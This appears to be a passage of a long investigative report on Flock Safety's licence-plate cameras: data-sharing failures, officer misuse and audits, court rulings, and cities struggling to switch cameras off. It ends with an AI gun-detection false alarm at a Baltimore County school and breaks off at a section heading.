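Flock says that its customers own this data and decide who can search it, though its contract in Berkeley, California, also gives Flock a perpetual licence to keep anonymised derivatives of the data (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026). An administrator at each police agency chooses in the software whether to share with particular agencies, the whole state or the whole country. The nationwide option, National Lookup, lets members search one another's records. Flock told Congress in August 2025 that 75% of its customers had joined (Dodds,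 *Inside the AI police tech firm whose data is being fed*). Officers search by entering a plate and a reason, generally without a warrant, and one search covers every camera their agency can access.

The Almanac reported that police in Palo Alto, California, found their cameras had been open to nationwide searches since at least July 2023, and that the Missouri State Highway Patrol was among the agencies searching. Flock told the Palo Alto police that none of the out-of-state or federal searches had matched a Palo Alto record. The logs list every search, including those without a match, so the number of logged searches grows far faster than the number of cars found.

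A search is proper only if it meets three conditions. The software's logins and sharing settings must allow it, and so must the law, which differs between states. The officer must also have a legitimate reason to look for that particular car. The software can enforce a statute only if someone has turned the statute into a setting, and its only information about the officer's reason is what the officer enters.

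### Settings that failed in California

California's Senate Bill 34 bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Oxnard police set their Flock system to "California only" when they deployed it in December 2023. An audit later found that Department of Veterans Affairs police at Loma Linda, a federal force, had run two searches in May 2025 that included Oxnard's data. Both searches were for criminal investigations unrelated to immigration, but state law still appears to have barred the sharing. According to edhat's *Oxnard police suspend Flock license-plate readers* (2026), the department blamed a nationwide query function that Flock had enabled without the department's knowledge. Oxnard police suspended their 19 cameras in February 2026.

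Other departments' accounts of the same searches suggest a simpler mistake. Simi Valley Police Department's *FLOCK Safety Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR) Audit* (2026) also attributes the searches to the nationwide function, but explains that the statewide search group included the Loma Linda force because its office is in California. Flock told the El Cerrito Police Department that its system may have misidentified the force as a state agency. The dates favour this explanation, since Flock had withdrawn National Lookup from all California agencies two months before the searches. The withdrawal did not end all out-of-state access, however, as the city police in Ventura found that two out-of-state agencies had queried their data between March and mid-September 2025.

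The sheriff's office in Ventura County switched National Lookup off in June 2023, yet agencies outside California queried its data just over 364,000 times between 19 February and 19 March 2025. In 299 of those searches, the stated reason referred to immigration enforcement. Ventura County Sheriff's Office's *Flock Safety Automated License Plate Readers and Data Security* (2026) reports that, according to Flock, a county administrator, a Flock employee or a software bug could have switched the feature back on. The office ruled out its own staff, but could not establish the cause because Flock's technical logs recorded who searched and not who changed the setting that let them search. Flock also could not say whether any of the queries had matched a Ventura County record.

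The sheriff's office discovered the searches in February 2026, almost a year after they had stopped, and only because other agencies had reported similar errors. It now checks its settings and access logs daily, and Flock has begun keeping a permanent log of changes to sharing settings. In Mountain View, where an audit found that federal agencies had gained access, the police chief turned off all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026. The city later announced that the council had decided to remove them.

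### Illinois and searches for immigration enforcement

A 2023 Illinois law prohibits operators of licence-plate readers from sharing data to help enforce immigration or abortion laws. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras, some in Illinois, for a woman who officers said had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her life. Dodds reports that public records later showed his office was investigating the death of the fetus and had discussed whether it could charge the woman.

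The Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit in June after Texas police searched Illinois cameras. His office sampled 12 local agencies. In August it announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data through a pilot programme and lacked proper safeguards on sharing. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* adds that Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) cites 404 Media's reporting that the border agency could access some 80,000 cameras, including those in Illinois.

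Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide. It told Congress that internal miscommunication had led it to tell customers, wrongly, that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security. Customers had relied on that assurance, as an agency must when it cannot see its vendor's arrangements with other customers. Marlow and Stanley (2026) report in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that the police chief in Loveland, Colorado, asked Flock whether federal agents were using the town's data, and Flock told him that they no longer had access.

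Local officers can still search on federal agents' behalf after a federal pilot ends. In 2025, 404 Media found thousands of immigration-related searches that local police had run for federal agencies. For some, the only reason listed was "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). Some officers lent federal agents their logins. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) reported that a search log from Riverside County, California, showed local police searching on behalf of ICE and the Border Patrol. In October 2025, a whistleblower told police in Capitola, California, that out-of-state agencies had been able to search their data, which they had not known, according to Santa Cruz Local's *ICE accessed Capitola license plate data* (2025). Records suggested that some of those agencies had searched on ICE's behalf.

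A San Francisco police audit found 299 searches over about a year that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center had run for federal or out-of-state bodies. Zhou (2026), in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*, reports that the police then ended the centre's access. The searches had passed every technical check because the centre was an authorised user in California. The sharing setting worked as intended, but it could not show on whose behalf the centre was searching.

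Flock says that ICE has no direct access to its system. Marlow and Stanley reply that the question was always whether ICE had any access at all, and the search logs support their view that it did.

### What an audit log can catch

The Post investigation found in August 2026 that at least 50 US officers had been charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those women's new partners, or women they wanted to meet. These officers had valid logins and mostly used the system as designed, so a sharing setting would not have stopped them.

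An audit log can expose this kind of abuse because it preserves patterns that no single search reveals. A reviewer can look for repeated searches of the same plate, searches outside an officer's shift, or searches of a plate with no connection to any case. Marci Bakely, a woman in Georgia, discovered that a former boyfriend had looked up her car and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. Almost any rule for spotting unusual use would have flagged him, since he searched dozens of times in some weeks, often between midnight and 4 a.m.

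But the boyfriend was the police chief of a nearby town. He told Bakely that he had used Flock, and she later found the searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs released under public records laws. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not show that the stalking was continuing. Three months later, state investigators arrested the chief on charges including stalking. He died before a trial.

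Even an honest reviewer may have too little information to judge a search. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group obtained the police logs and found that 85% of searches had one-word reasons, such as "drugs" or "suspicious", and fewer than 3% referred to a criminal case. A Milwaukee officer entered "investigation" each time he looked up two plates for private reasons, according to charging documents described in IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* (2026). That case, too, was discovered because a victim checked her plate on Have I Been Flocked.

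There are too many searches to review by hand. Oxnard's system received more than 5 million in 2025, or about 13,700 a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 38 hours to get through one day's logs. An agency can review its own officers' searches more easily than those of outsiders, but it may not want to find misuse. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct for allegedly using Flock to watch someone. He had been investigating another officer for misusing the system.

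In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, software that scans the logs for suspicious patterns and notifies an administrator. It helped uncover the misuse in Savannah, Georgia, where the police department opened an investigation on 27 July and dismissed four officers and two civilian employees. Some of the searches involved acquaintances and family members, and one officer had let staff of an outside agency use the system. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation announced the first arrests on 21 August in *GBI Arrests Four Former Savannah Police Department Employees* (2026). The department's professional standards office now audits searches every week. Flock also credits the tool with flagging misconduct in Albany, Georgia, where the police dismissed five officers.

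The Savannah agency had a log, software that searched it for patterns, and managers willing to act on what the software found. Many agencies had only the log, and roughly one in four had switched on Audit Assistance when the Post investigation appeared. NYU's Policing Project, which studies police technology, counted 13 states that require police to audit their use of plate readers. Even a clear record of misuse may have no consequences. In Idaho, the attorney general's office brought no charges against a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, partly because misuse of a plate reader is not a separate crime there.

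### The August 2026 changes

About a week after the Post investigation, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced new controls, which he set out in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). The ACLU responded to them point by point in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026).

Flock plans to require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026, a feature it has offered as an option since July 2025. According to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about not giving your* (2026), the code must come from the agency's own records system, so a reviewer can check whether the plate has anything to do with the case. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system then flags the search for an administrator. The ACLU doubts that the rule will work, because officers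 easily got round Flock's earlier checks on search reasons. One version, meant to block forbidden searches, accepted "hehehe" as a reason. A real case number is harder to make up, but an officer could still use one from a burglary case to search for a former partner's car, and only someone who opened the case file would notice.

Audit Assistance also becomes compulsory by the end of the year. Langley's post adds that Flock will automatically lock out a user whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behaviour, until an administrator has reviewed the activity. It gives no date, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reported at the time that Flock was still considering the lockout. The company keeps the criteria secret so that abusers cannot avoid them. This is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot judge the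 tool from its rules, and the ACLU notes that nobody has evaluated it independently. In some towns the police chief is the Flock administrator, so an abusive chief could review his own suspension. Langley said he hoped that mayors and city managers would press for regular audits or outside supervision.

With the new offence filters, a city can let another agency search its cameras for a stolen car or a missing person and block searches for immigration enforcement. The filters rely on the offence the searching officer declares. Flock had already made officers choose the offence from a menu in December 2025, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The ACLU objects that a menu gives officers a list of acceptable answers, whether or not they are true. The filters cannot detect a false answer, but they should stop officers who are open about an immigration search,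 and they give a city firmer grounds for complaint against one who lies.

The fourth change cuts the default retention period from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current periods, and an agency can extend its own to as long as a year if an elected official or governing body approves. A new feature called Evidence Mode preserves records for investigations that take longer. Langley argues that a week is usually enough, because over 90% of police searches made without a full plate number happen within that time.

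The ACLU recommends 48 hours but calls the shorter seven-day default a possible step forward, depending on how Evidence Mode works. Langley's post describes detectives choosing specific records to preserve, but the announcement that the ACLU quotes says more broadly that data is preserved when an officer ties a search to a case number. Nearly every search will soon need a case code, so under that wording the results of nearly every search could be kept beyond seven days. Shorter retention also does little against someone who searches every day. It would limit how far back a stalker could see on the first search, but Bakely's former boyfriend could still have followed her from week to week much as he did.

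Flock had resisted such requirements. Langley told Forbes in 2025 that it was not the company's job "to police the police". In August 2026 he said he had expected local lawmakers to make the optional safeguards compulsory, but they had not. He told The Verge "we got this one wrong" about the case-code rule, according to Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse* (2026). Max Isaacs of the Policing Project welcomed the rule but argued that the law should require it of all vendors, so that the public does not have to rely on one company.

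Flock mainly argues that the benefits are large and the abuse is rare. The company says its technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year. Ventura County's sheriff, though critical of Flock, describes a homicide inquiry in which a search of plate data produced a suspect's full plate number within eight minutes of the call to dispatch. Individual cases like this are convincing, but the company's figure is harder to assess because it does not show how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway.

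Langley argues that the logs exposed officers whose abuse would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The 46 known Flock cases amount to about 0.03% of its active users, but that figure includes only people who were caught. The ACLU points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether audits catch 95% of them or 5%. With 46 known cases, the total would be about 48 abusers at the higher rate and 920 at the lower. The Post has confirmed more than a dozen further cases since publishing its investigation.

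### The stop of Amber Newell

Alerts from a hot list carry a different risk from searches, because officers act on them at once and may expect an armed suspect. On 6 August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, received a Flock alert for a car that Milwaukee police had linked to a homicide. They stopped it on a motorway with guns drawn and handcuffed the driver, Amber Newell. When they contacted Milwaukee police, they learned that the department no longer wanted the car or anyone in it.

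Milwaukee police had already stopped Newell at gunpoint and towed the car, although she had no part in the homicide. Local broadcasters give different dates for that first stop. CBS 58's *Driver speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged* reports that police kept the car for two weeks, that Newell lost her job, and that a Flock camera flagged the car again almost as soon as she got it back. On body-camera video, a Brookfield officer says of the Milwaukee police, "They never took it out of the system."

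Both police forces gave accurate but incomplete accounts. The Brookfield chief, Garcia (2026), said that his officers had not stopped the "wrong" vehicle, since it was the one named in the alert. A Milwaukee police spokesperson told TMJ4 that "this was not a Flock issue" and that staff had inadvertently left the alert in the system (*Brookfield police chief defends officers' high-risk traffic stop based on Flock alert*). The camera had read the plate correctly and the software had matched it correctly, but the hot-list entry was out of date.

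Langley's post describes the officer who confirms the plate before acting as the final safeguard. In Newell's case, the plate would have matched and the stop would still have gone ahead. Officers needed to ask Milwaukee police whether they still wanted the car, but the answer came only after the stop. Waiting for an answer is risky when the suspect may be armed and the car is moving. It would be less risky to remove the entry whenever police release a vehicle, or to have entries expire unless a named officer renews them. Twelve Milwaukee aldermen have since asked the police chief for prompt removal of alerts and for human verification before an alert contributes to a high-risk stop.

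The same post says that Flock's safeguards keep human-reported errors below nine per million alerts. That figure depends on how often people notice and report errors. If officers reported only one error in 100, the true rate would be close to 900 per million. The figure would probably leave out Newell's stop, because Milwaukee police attributed the mistake to their own staff. It also excludes wanted cars that the cameras misread and therefore never flagged.

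Flock's figure is also a share of all alerts, many of which may lead to no action. A driver would want to know what share of the stops that follow an alert involve someone the police had no current reason to stop. An auditor would need a random sample of these stops to measure that, with the photograph, the hot-list entry as it stood at the time, and the outcome for each. Supporting Flock's figure by sampling alerts would take far more work, because by the 3/n rule from the previous section, reviewers would have to check about 333,000 alerts and find no errors.

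### Courts and state laws

US law is unsettled on whether police need a warrant to search stored plate records. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts have long held that drivers have little privacy on a public road. The dispute is over whether a month of sightings, taken together, reveals more about a driver than the separate sightings do.

In October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled that a sheriff's deputy had needed a warrant to look up a car in Flock's system. He had searched for it before seeing any offence, for no apparent reason except its California plates. The search returned a month of locations, with more than 50 sightings across several states. Hill excluded the evidence from the traffic stop that followed. Hindustan Times' *Flock cameras and the Fourth Amendment* notes that the ruling does not ban the cameras or bind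 other courts nationwide. Flock expects a higher court to overturn it.

Other judges have disagreed. In January 2026, a federal court upheld the camera programme in Norfolk, Virginia, finding that it was not a search, according to *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* (Parsi, 2026), which criticises the decision. A county judge in Ohio ruled for the police a week after Hill's decision. In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama directly rejected Hill's reasoning. He held that the database offers snapshots of a car at particular moments and that a court should not speculate about what Flock may be able to do in future, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026).

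The snapshot argument is strong for one alert or a few sightings but much weaker for a search that returns 50 sightings, because the officer learns where somebody goes and how often. The US Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the Constitution protects even a fairly short period of phone-location records, but The Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) explains that information visible to anyone on a public road is a harder case. The law professor Matthew Tokson is more confident in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026). He reads the recent decisions as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional, but this understates how many courts have ruled the other way.

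Requiring a warrant would change oversight more than any of Flock's new controls, because a judge would examine the officer's reason before the search, whereas case codes and audits mostly allow review afterwards. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, favours a warrant requirement. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies and vendors, warns that it could delay the response to an active threat. An exception for emergencies would partly address that objection, but somebody would have to check how often officers used it.

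State legislatures have so far focused on how long plate data is kept and how it is shared. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (2026) cites a count of 27 states with laws on plate readers as of September 2026. Connecticut, Maine, Virginia and Washington require deletion of routine data within 21 days, while Nebraska allows 180. Indiana's law covers only homeowners' associations and sets no deadline for deletion. At least five states passed or updated laws in 2026, according to Land Line's *Your truck is on camera. Who gets to track it?* (2026).

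Some governors acted without waiting for legislation. An executive order in Missouri requires deletion of most data within 30 days, forbids vendors from selling the data, and makes misuse grounds for immediate criminal referral. It covers state agencies and state-funded police, and the governor asked local agencies to follow it voluntarily, according to KCUR's *Missouri governor orders guardrails on Flock cameras and automated license plate readers* (2026). Florida's transport department gave police 30 days from 31 August to take plate readers off state roads, but 98% of the state's plate readers are on local roads or private property, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras are officially banned on state roads in Florida* (2026).

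Cities can also end their contracts with plate-reader companies, and Tokson reports that more than 80 have cancelled or declined to renew one. But in the Chicago suburbs, residents reportedly caught Flock workers reinstalling cameras that a city had ordered the company to take down.

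## Cities that could not switch off their cameras

On 26 August 2025, Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, ordered all 19 of its Flock cameras switched off because an Illinois audit had found that the company gave federal border agents access to the state's data. Within a month, Flock had taken down most of the cameras and then reinstalled the ones it had removed. Other cities have since had similar trouble, largely because Flock owns the cameras, runs their software and handles their repairs.

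### Evanston

The City of Evanston announced in *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025) that it had stopped collecting and sharing license plate data and that the contract would end on 26 September. Until then, Evanston's police could still search other agencies' records.

Flock disputed the termination. Stop Flock's *City of Evanston* quotes the city as calling the breach "material, intentional, and cannot be cured". Whether the breach could be cured matters because Flock's standard terms give a party in breach 30 days to fix it. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, replied that the company knew of no substantiated basis for the allegations. The contract cost $48,500 a year, and Ban the Cams' *City could be on the hook for $145,500* (2025) says the city could owe three times that if it was found to have acted improperly.

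The city had 18 fixed Flock cameras and a 19th that could be attached to a police car. Flock had taken down 15 of the fixed cameras by 8 September, but by 23 September it had reinstalled all 15, apparently without permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist order, and on 24 September a reporter saw black plastic taped over one of the cameras. Flock then said that the cameras "are not active and will be uninstalled", but it did not answer questions about why it had put them back, according to the Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*. Flock removed them in early 2026.

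It is less certain whether any of them recorded traffic after the order. Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras* reports that the city believed they had, and that the RoundTable found new data in Flock's public figures after the removal. Those figures appear on a "transparency portal", a web page that typically shows how many vehicles the cameras detected in the previous 30 days. This count can stay above zero for a month after a shutdown, so a count above zero in Evanston would prove little before about 25 September. A single record with a camera's number and a date after the order would settle the question, but Flock holds the records.

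### Repair orders that turned cameras back on

The evidence from Eugene, Oregon, is much stronger. The city paused its 57 cameras in mid-October 2025. On 3 December Ky Fireside, who campaigns against the cameras, noticed that the city's portal showed nearly 8,500 vehicles in the previous 30 days. That period began more than two weeks after the pause.

Flock gave its fullest explanation in Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Flock activated camera during pause, chief says, pushing city to axe contract* (2025). The company had stopped the cameras from taking pictures, but a separate "compute box" kept running maintenance software. Flock's system then automatically sent a technician, and the repair turned the camera back on. A spokesperson said this had happened to two cameras. Because cities rarely asked for a pause, the spokesperson said, Flock had no process for stopping repair orders during one,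 but it had since begun to block them.

Neighbouring Springfield had the same fault a month earlier. The Chronicle's *Residents still questioning use of Flock cameras in Springfield* reports that the city's police chief told a public meeting she would know if the cameras came on. The next day, police announced that a technician had reactivated one on 7 November. They had been making random checks, but they found out because the camera flagged a stolen car. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Flock's technicians installed two cameras in late November under a work order issued before the city shut down its other 16. According to City of Cambridge (2025), Flock itself told the city, and the city then ended the contract.

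Grass Valley, California, took its cameras down itself. The police chief announced on 11 August 2026 that the department would stop using plate readers, and it sent Flock termination notices by email and certified mail. In the following weeks, residents saw a utility truck putting cameras back, and officers disconnected at least two, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*. Flock said the city had removed the cameras before the company finished processing the cancellation, so its system treated the missing cameras as broken and ordered replacements, according to TechSpot, which cites the broadcaster Fox40. The police said Flock was still following the maintenance terms of a contract they had cancelled.

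The explanation is plausible, since a system that checks only whether a camera is online cannot distinguish a broken camera from an unwanted one, but it has become less satisfying with each repetition. Nine months after Flock said it had begun blocking such orders, police in Dayton, Minnesota, learned of one and told Flock not to carry it out. FOX 9's *Flock cameras reinstalled in Dayton despite city officials telling them not to* reports that Flock put the camera back into service anyway, and that the city then found a second. Automation may explain how the order arose, but not why nobody cancelled it after the city objected.

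### Dayton, Ohio, and a Wisconsin mayor's complaint

Dayton, Ohio, suspended its cameras in May 2026 after finding that outside organizations had made more than 7,000 immigration-related searches of its data, which city policy prohibited. Workers then pulled black bags over all 72 fixed cameras. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that the police were unsure whether the cameras were still active and that the city did not seem to know whether it could take them down. *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the city's later account that the cameras had been inactive since the suspension and that the bags were meant to reassure residents. Both accounts could be true if officials believed the cameras were off but could not prove it. Flock repeated to Rogelberg that customers control their data,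 but did not address the shutdown.

A Wisconsin mayor said that Flock cameras "have been activated without city council approval". Techdirt's *Flock (Again!) Activates A Camera System* names the city as Menominee, probably meaning Menomonie, and attributes the activation to Flock. But the mayor does not say in the quoted statement who turned the cameras on, and Techdirt reports no explanation from Flock. A police department could have done it. In Chetek, another Wisconsin city, police installed two Flock cameras in May 2026 without first consulting the council or the mayor, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Chetek Police Department*.

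### Five meanings of "off"

These disputes are hard to follow partly because "switching off" can mean five different acts, and a city may have done one but not the others.

| Act | Who held the power | Proof the city could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop capture | Flock, remotely; the city could cover or unplug the camera | Flock's word, the portal's count, or a test with a known car |
| Stop upload | Flock, through the device's software; cutting the power also works | A search that finds no new records, though the device may still store some |
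| End others' access to stored records | The police administrator, through sharing settings, on a system that Flock runs | The settings page and the log of outside searches |
| Delete the records | Flock, on the schedule in the contract | A written statement from Flock |
| Remove the hardware | Flock, as the owner | A look at the pole, repeated later |

Covering a camera's lens with a bag may not stop it from recording. Police in Excelsior Springs, Missouri, discovered in November 2026 that their 15 bagged cameras were still recording through the plastic using infrared light. Most of the images showed only headlights and taillights, but a few showed license plates, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared*. The bags did not stop uploads either. In El Cerrito, California, residents filmed lights flickering on cameras after the contract with Flock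 had ended. Police said the lights were motion-activated infrared signals, and Flock said the cameras had captured no images since the termination. KTVU's *El Cerrito Flock cameras to be removed; flickering lights spotted* cites no independent check.

Cities have the most control over sharing. Northeaster's *Heights cancels contract with Flock* reports that police in Columbia Heights, Minnesota, cut off every other agency's access while their seven cameras were still standing. But a settings page is imperfect proof that sharing is off, since Ventura County's sharing came back on and nobody could say who had done it. Closing access also doesn't remove data that another agency has already copied.

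Deletion is the hardest step to verify. The February version of Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) gives the company a perpetual licence to use customers' data to support and improve its products, and that licence continues after the contract ends. Stanley, writing for the ACLU, objects that Flock may therefore keep using records of drivers after a city has left and lost its own access. Flock Safety replies in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) that customers still own and control their data. That ownership is of limited use to a city that wants the data deleted. Haley (2026) writes in *Building on Trust* that new terms issued in August clarify what Flock must delete when a contract ends, but these do not change contracts that customers had already negotiated.

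### Why a council's vote was not enough

Flock leases its cameras. Under the February terms, a customer may not remove, reposition, adjust or otherwise take control of the hardware. A customer that does so loses its warranties and gives Flock grounds to end the contract, which is unlikely to deter a city trying to leave. The terms also don't list the ban among the clauses that survive termination. But the cameras remain Flock's property, and cities have been wary of touching them. Eugene's police chief at first refused even to cover the cameras there with bags, because they "don't belong to us by contract". Flock proposed to collect them in late January, but the city took down 55 of the 57 itself before Christmas, according to KLCC's *City of Eugene says it's taken down most of its Flock cameras* (2025).

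After termination, Flock must remove its hardware within a "commercially reasonable" period, with no number of days specified. The same phrase appears in the contract of Santa Ana, California. Flock told Dayton, Minnesota, that removal would take 60 days, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*.

Verona, Wisconsin, waited months for Flock to collect three cameras after its council voted not to renew the contract. Emails in 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* show that Flock told the city not to remove the cameras, that a Flock employee was unsure whether anyone could disable them remotely, and that a work order scheduled them for maintenance instead of removal. Flock said the confusion arose because Verona had declined to renew the contract rather than cancelling it midway.

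Some delays have more ordinary causes. Flagstaff, Arizona, had its cameras deactivated immediately after a vote in December 2025 but then waited until late January for Flock to get a roadside work permit, according to Flagscanner's *City of Flagstaff provides update on removal of Flock safety cameras* (2026). Flock may also have been short of crews. Jacobs, in *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, cites a campaign group's count of 90 cities and counties that ended contracts in August 2026 alone.

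The length of the contract can matter more than the removal. Santa Ana's contract renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before the term ends. Flock's February terms allowed a customer to leave early over an uncured breach or a violation of law, but not because it had changed its mind. A public body could also leave if it had no money for the next year, but the terms excluded "discretionary budget decisions", so a council could not leave by voting to stop paying. Flock dropped that exclusion in August. Elgin Community College in Illinois had no such exit. According to CBS News' *Flock cameras removed from Elgin Community College campus*, Flock refused to cancel early, and the college kept bags over its six cameras until the contract ran out in April 2026. Someone, presumably a Flock contractor sent to fix the cameras, took the bags off several times.

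Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told NPR that cities control how long data is stored and who receives it (Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*), but neither power lets a city stop a camera. The police usually exercise the powers a city does have, and Eugene's police had installed the cameras without asking the council. When a council votes for a shutdown, it instructs the police department, which then asks Flock. Flock's maintenance system may still send out a contractor who doesn't know about the vote.

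### What would return the control

A contract could let the city suspend any camera at any time, with a deadline in hours, and require Flock to freeze all work orders for that camera. It could also set a removal date and let the city disconnect and store the cameras if Flock missed that date. Some places have done this without such a clause. The police chief of Crystal, Minnesota, took down the cameras and poles himself and put them in a garage for Flock to collect. A contract that the city could end at will would probably cost more, since a vendor that leases hardware needs time to recover what it spent.

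The city also needs a switch that it can operate without the vendor. A lockable power cut-off on the pole would work if it disconnected both the battery and the solar panel. Plymouth, Minnesota, improvised a cut-off in autumn 2026, when its police chief had the power cords disconnected after more than a week without a reply from Flock's head office. Flock later sent a contractor to replace one of the unplugged cameras, according to AutoSpies' *Why?*. The maintenance system therefore needs a "stopped by the customer" status, and the pole needs a tag that a contractor will see.

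Vandals, who have attacked Flock cameras in at least 36 states by NPR's count, could also reach an accessible cut-off. An officer could be tempted to use it to keep a particular journey from being recorded. A lock with two keys and a log of each use would reduce both risks but would slow the shutdown. Police would also lose alerts about stolen cars and missing people while the power was off, a loss the council has to accept openly when it votes.

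Confirming that a camera is off is hard because a camera without power cannot send any confirmation. One that still has power could use remote attestation to show that it is running approved software with capture disabled. Attestation would depend on the vendor's reference values, so the city should also test whether the camera still records plates. Staff could drive a car with a known plate past each camera and then search for the plate. If a working camera reads nine plates in ten and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses three separate passes is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The test covers only that day, and Springfield's experience suggests repeating it after any visit by a technician. The search also requires a working login. Plymouth suspended all its users' accounts the morning after the council's vote, which prevented misuse but left its staff unable to run such a search.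 Keeping one account for an auditor would have avoided the problem.

Under certified deletion, Flock would sign a statement listing the records it had erased, including backups and any copies kept for product development, and an outside auditor would have the right to inspect. Deletion can also destroy evidence. Springfield's police promised to delete everything the reactivated camera had collected, but those records showed what it had done during the shutdown, and one of them had led officers to a stolen car. Dayton set aside $30,000 to audit its search logs, which would be impossible if the logs were deleted along with the plate data. A city could keep the logs, move records from open cases into its own evidence store under a prosecutor's or court's order, and have Flock erase the rest. Defence lawyers would also need a chance to request records before the deletion date, because a sighting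 the police have no use for may support a defendant's alibi.

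## A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on a group of teenagers because software had mistaken a bag of Doritos for a firearm. School safety staff had noticed the mistake and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Unlike the cities that left Flock, which could not make their vendor carry out an order to stop, the school safety staff were able to stop the alert quickly. But it had also gone to people who could act on it without the safety staff.

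The software, Gun Detect, comes from the Virginia company Omnilert. It searches video from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like guns and does not use face recognition. The school district introduced it in 2023 and was running it in all 165 schools by the spring of 2024. The district reports more than 7,000 connected cameras, but the state inspector who later investigated counted 9,500. The Baltimore Banner reports that the contract costs $2.6 million over three years and ends in 2027.

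### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, who was 16, and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice, with crisps their coach had given them. At 7:04 p.m. the system issued an alert about an object in Allen's hand. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), three people reviewed the alert and cancelled it between 7:05 and 7:06. They were the district's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a police department official who works with the schools.

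At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The precinct sent officers at 7:21, according to the students' legal complaint, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026). The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

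According to the complaint, as retold in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four but searched only one. It also places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline and Omnilert's account. PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school* reports that officers found the crisp bag in a bin about three minutes into the stop.

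The principal made some effort to check the alert. She opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it to enlarge the image and tried to reach the safety staff, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the state inspector's report. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica story, adds that her message to the resource officer said the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt was no longer included by the time the call became a report of a person with a weapon.

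### Whether the vendor checked the image first

In the district's published description, the software generates an alert automatically and trained district staff review it immediately, with no mention of a check by Omnilert. But the company's spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that week that Omnilert's own monitoring team had looked at the image first. The spokesperson said the team "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the district within seconds.

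Omnilert's version is more convincing because the company admitted that its staff had passed a false alert. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the district allocates $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring. Parents who read only the district's statement would not have known that Omnilert employees look at pictures of their children, or that those employees had already made a mistake that evening.

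Outsiders can't judge how bad the mistake was because Omnilert, citing its privacy policy, would not release the image. Its spokesperson said the object still looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it was not one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. The district's reviewers reached the same conclusion within two minutes, though the short video that came with the picture may have helped them.

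### Who could send the police

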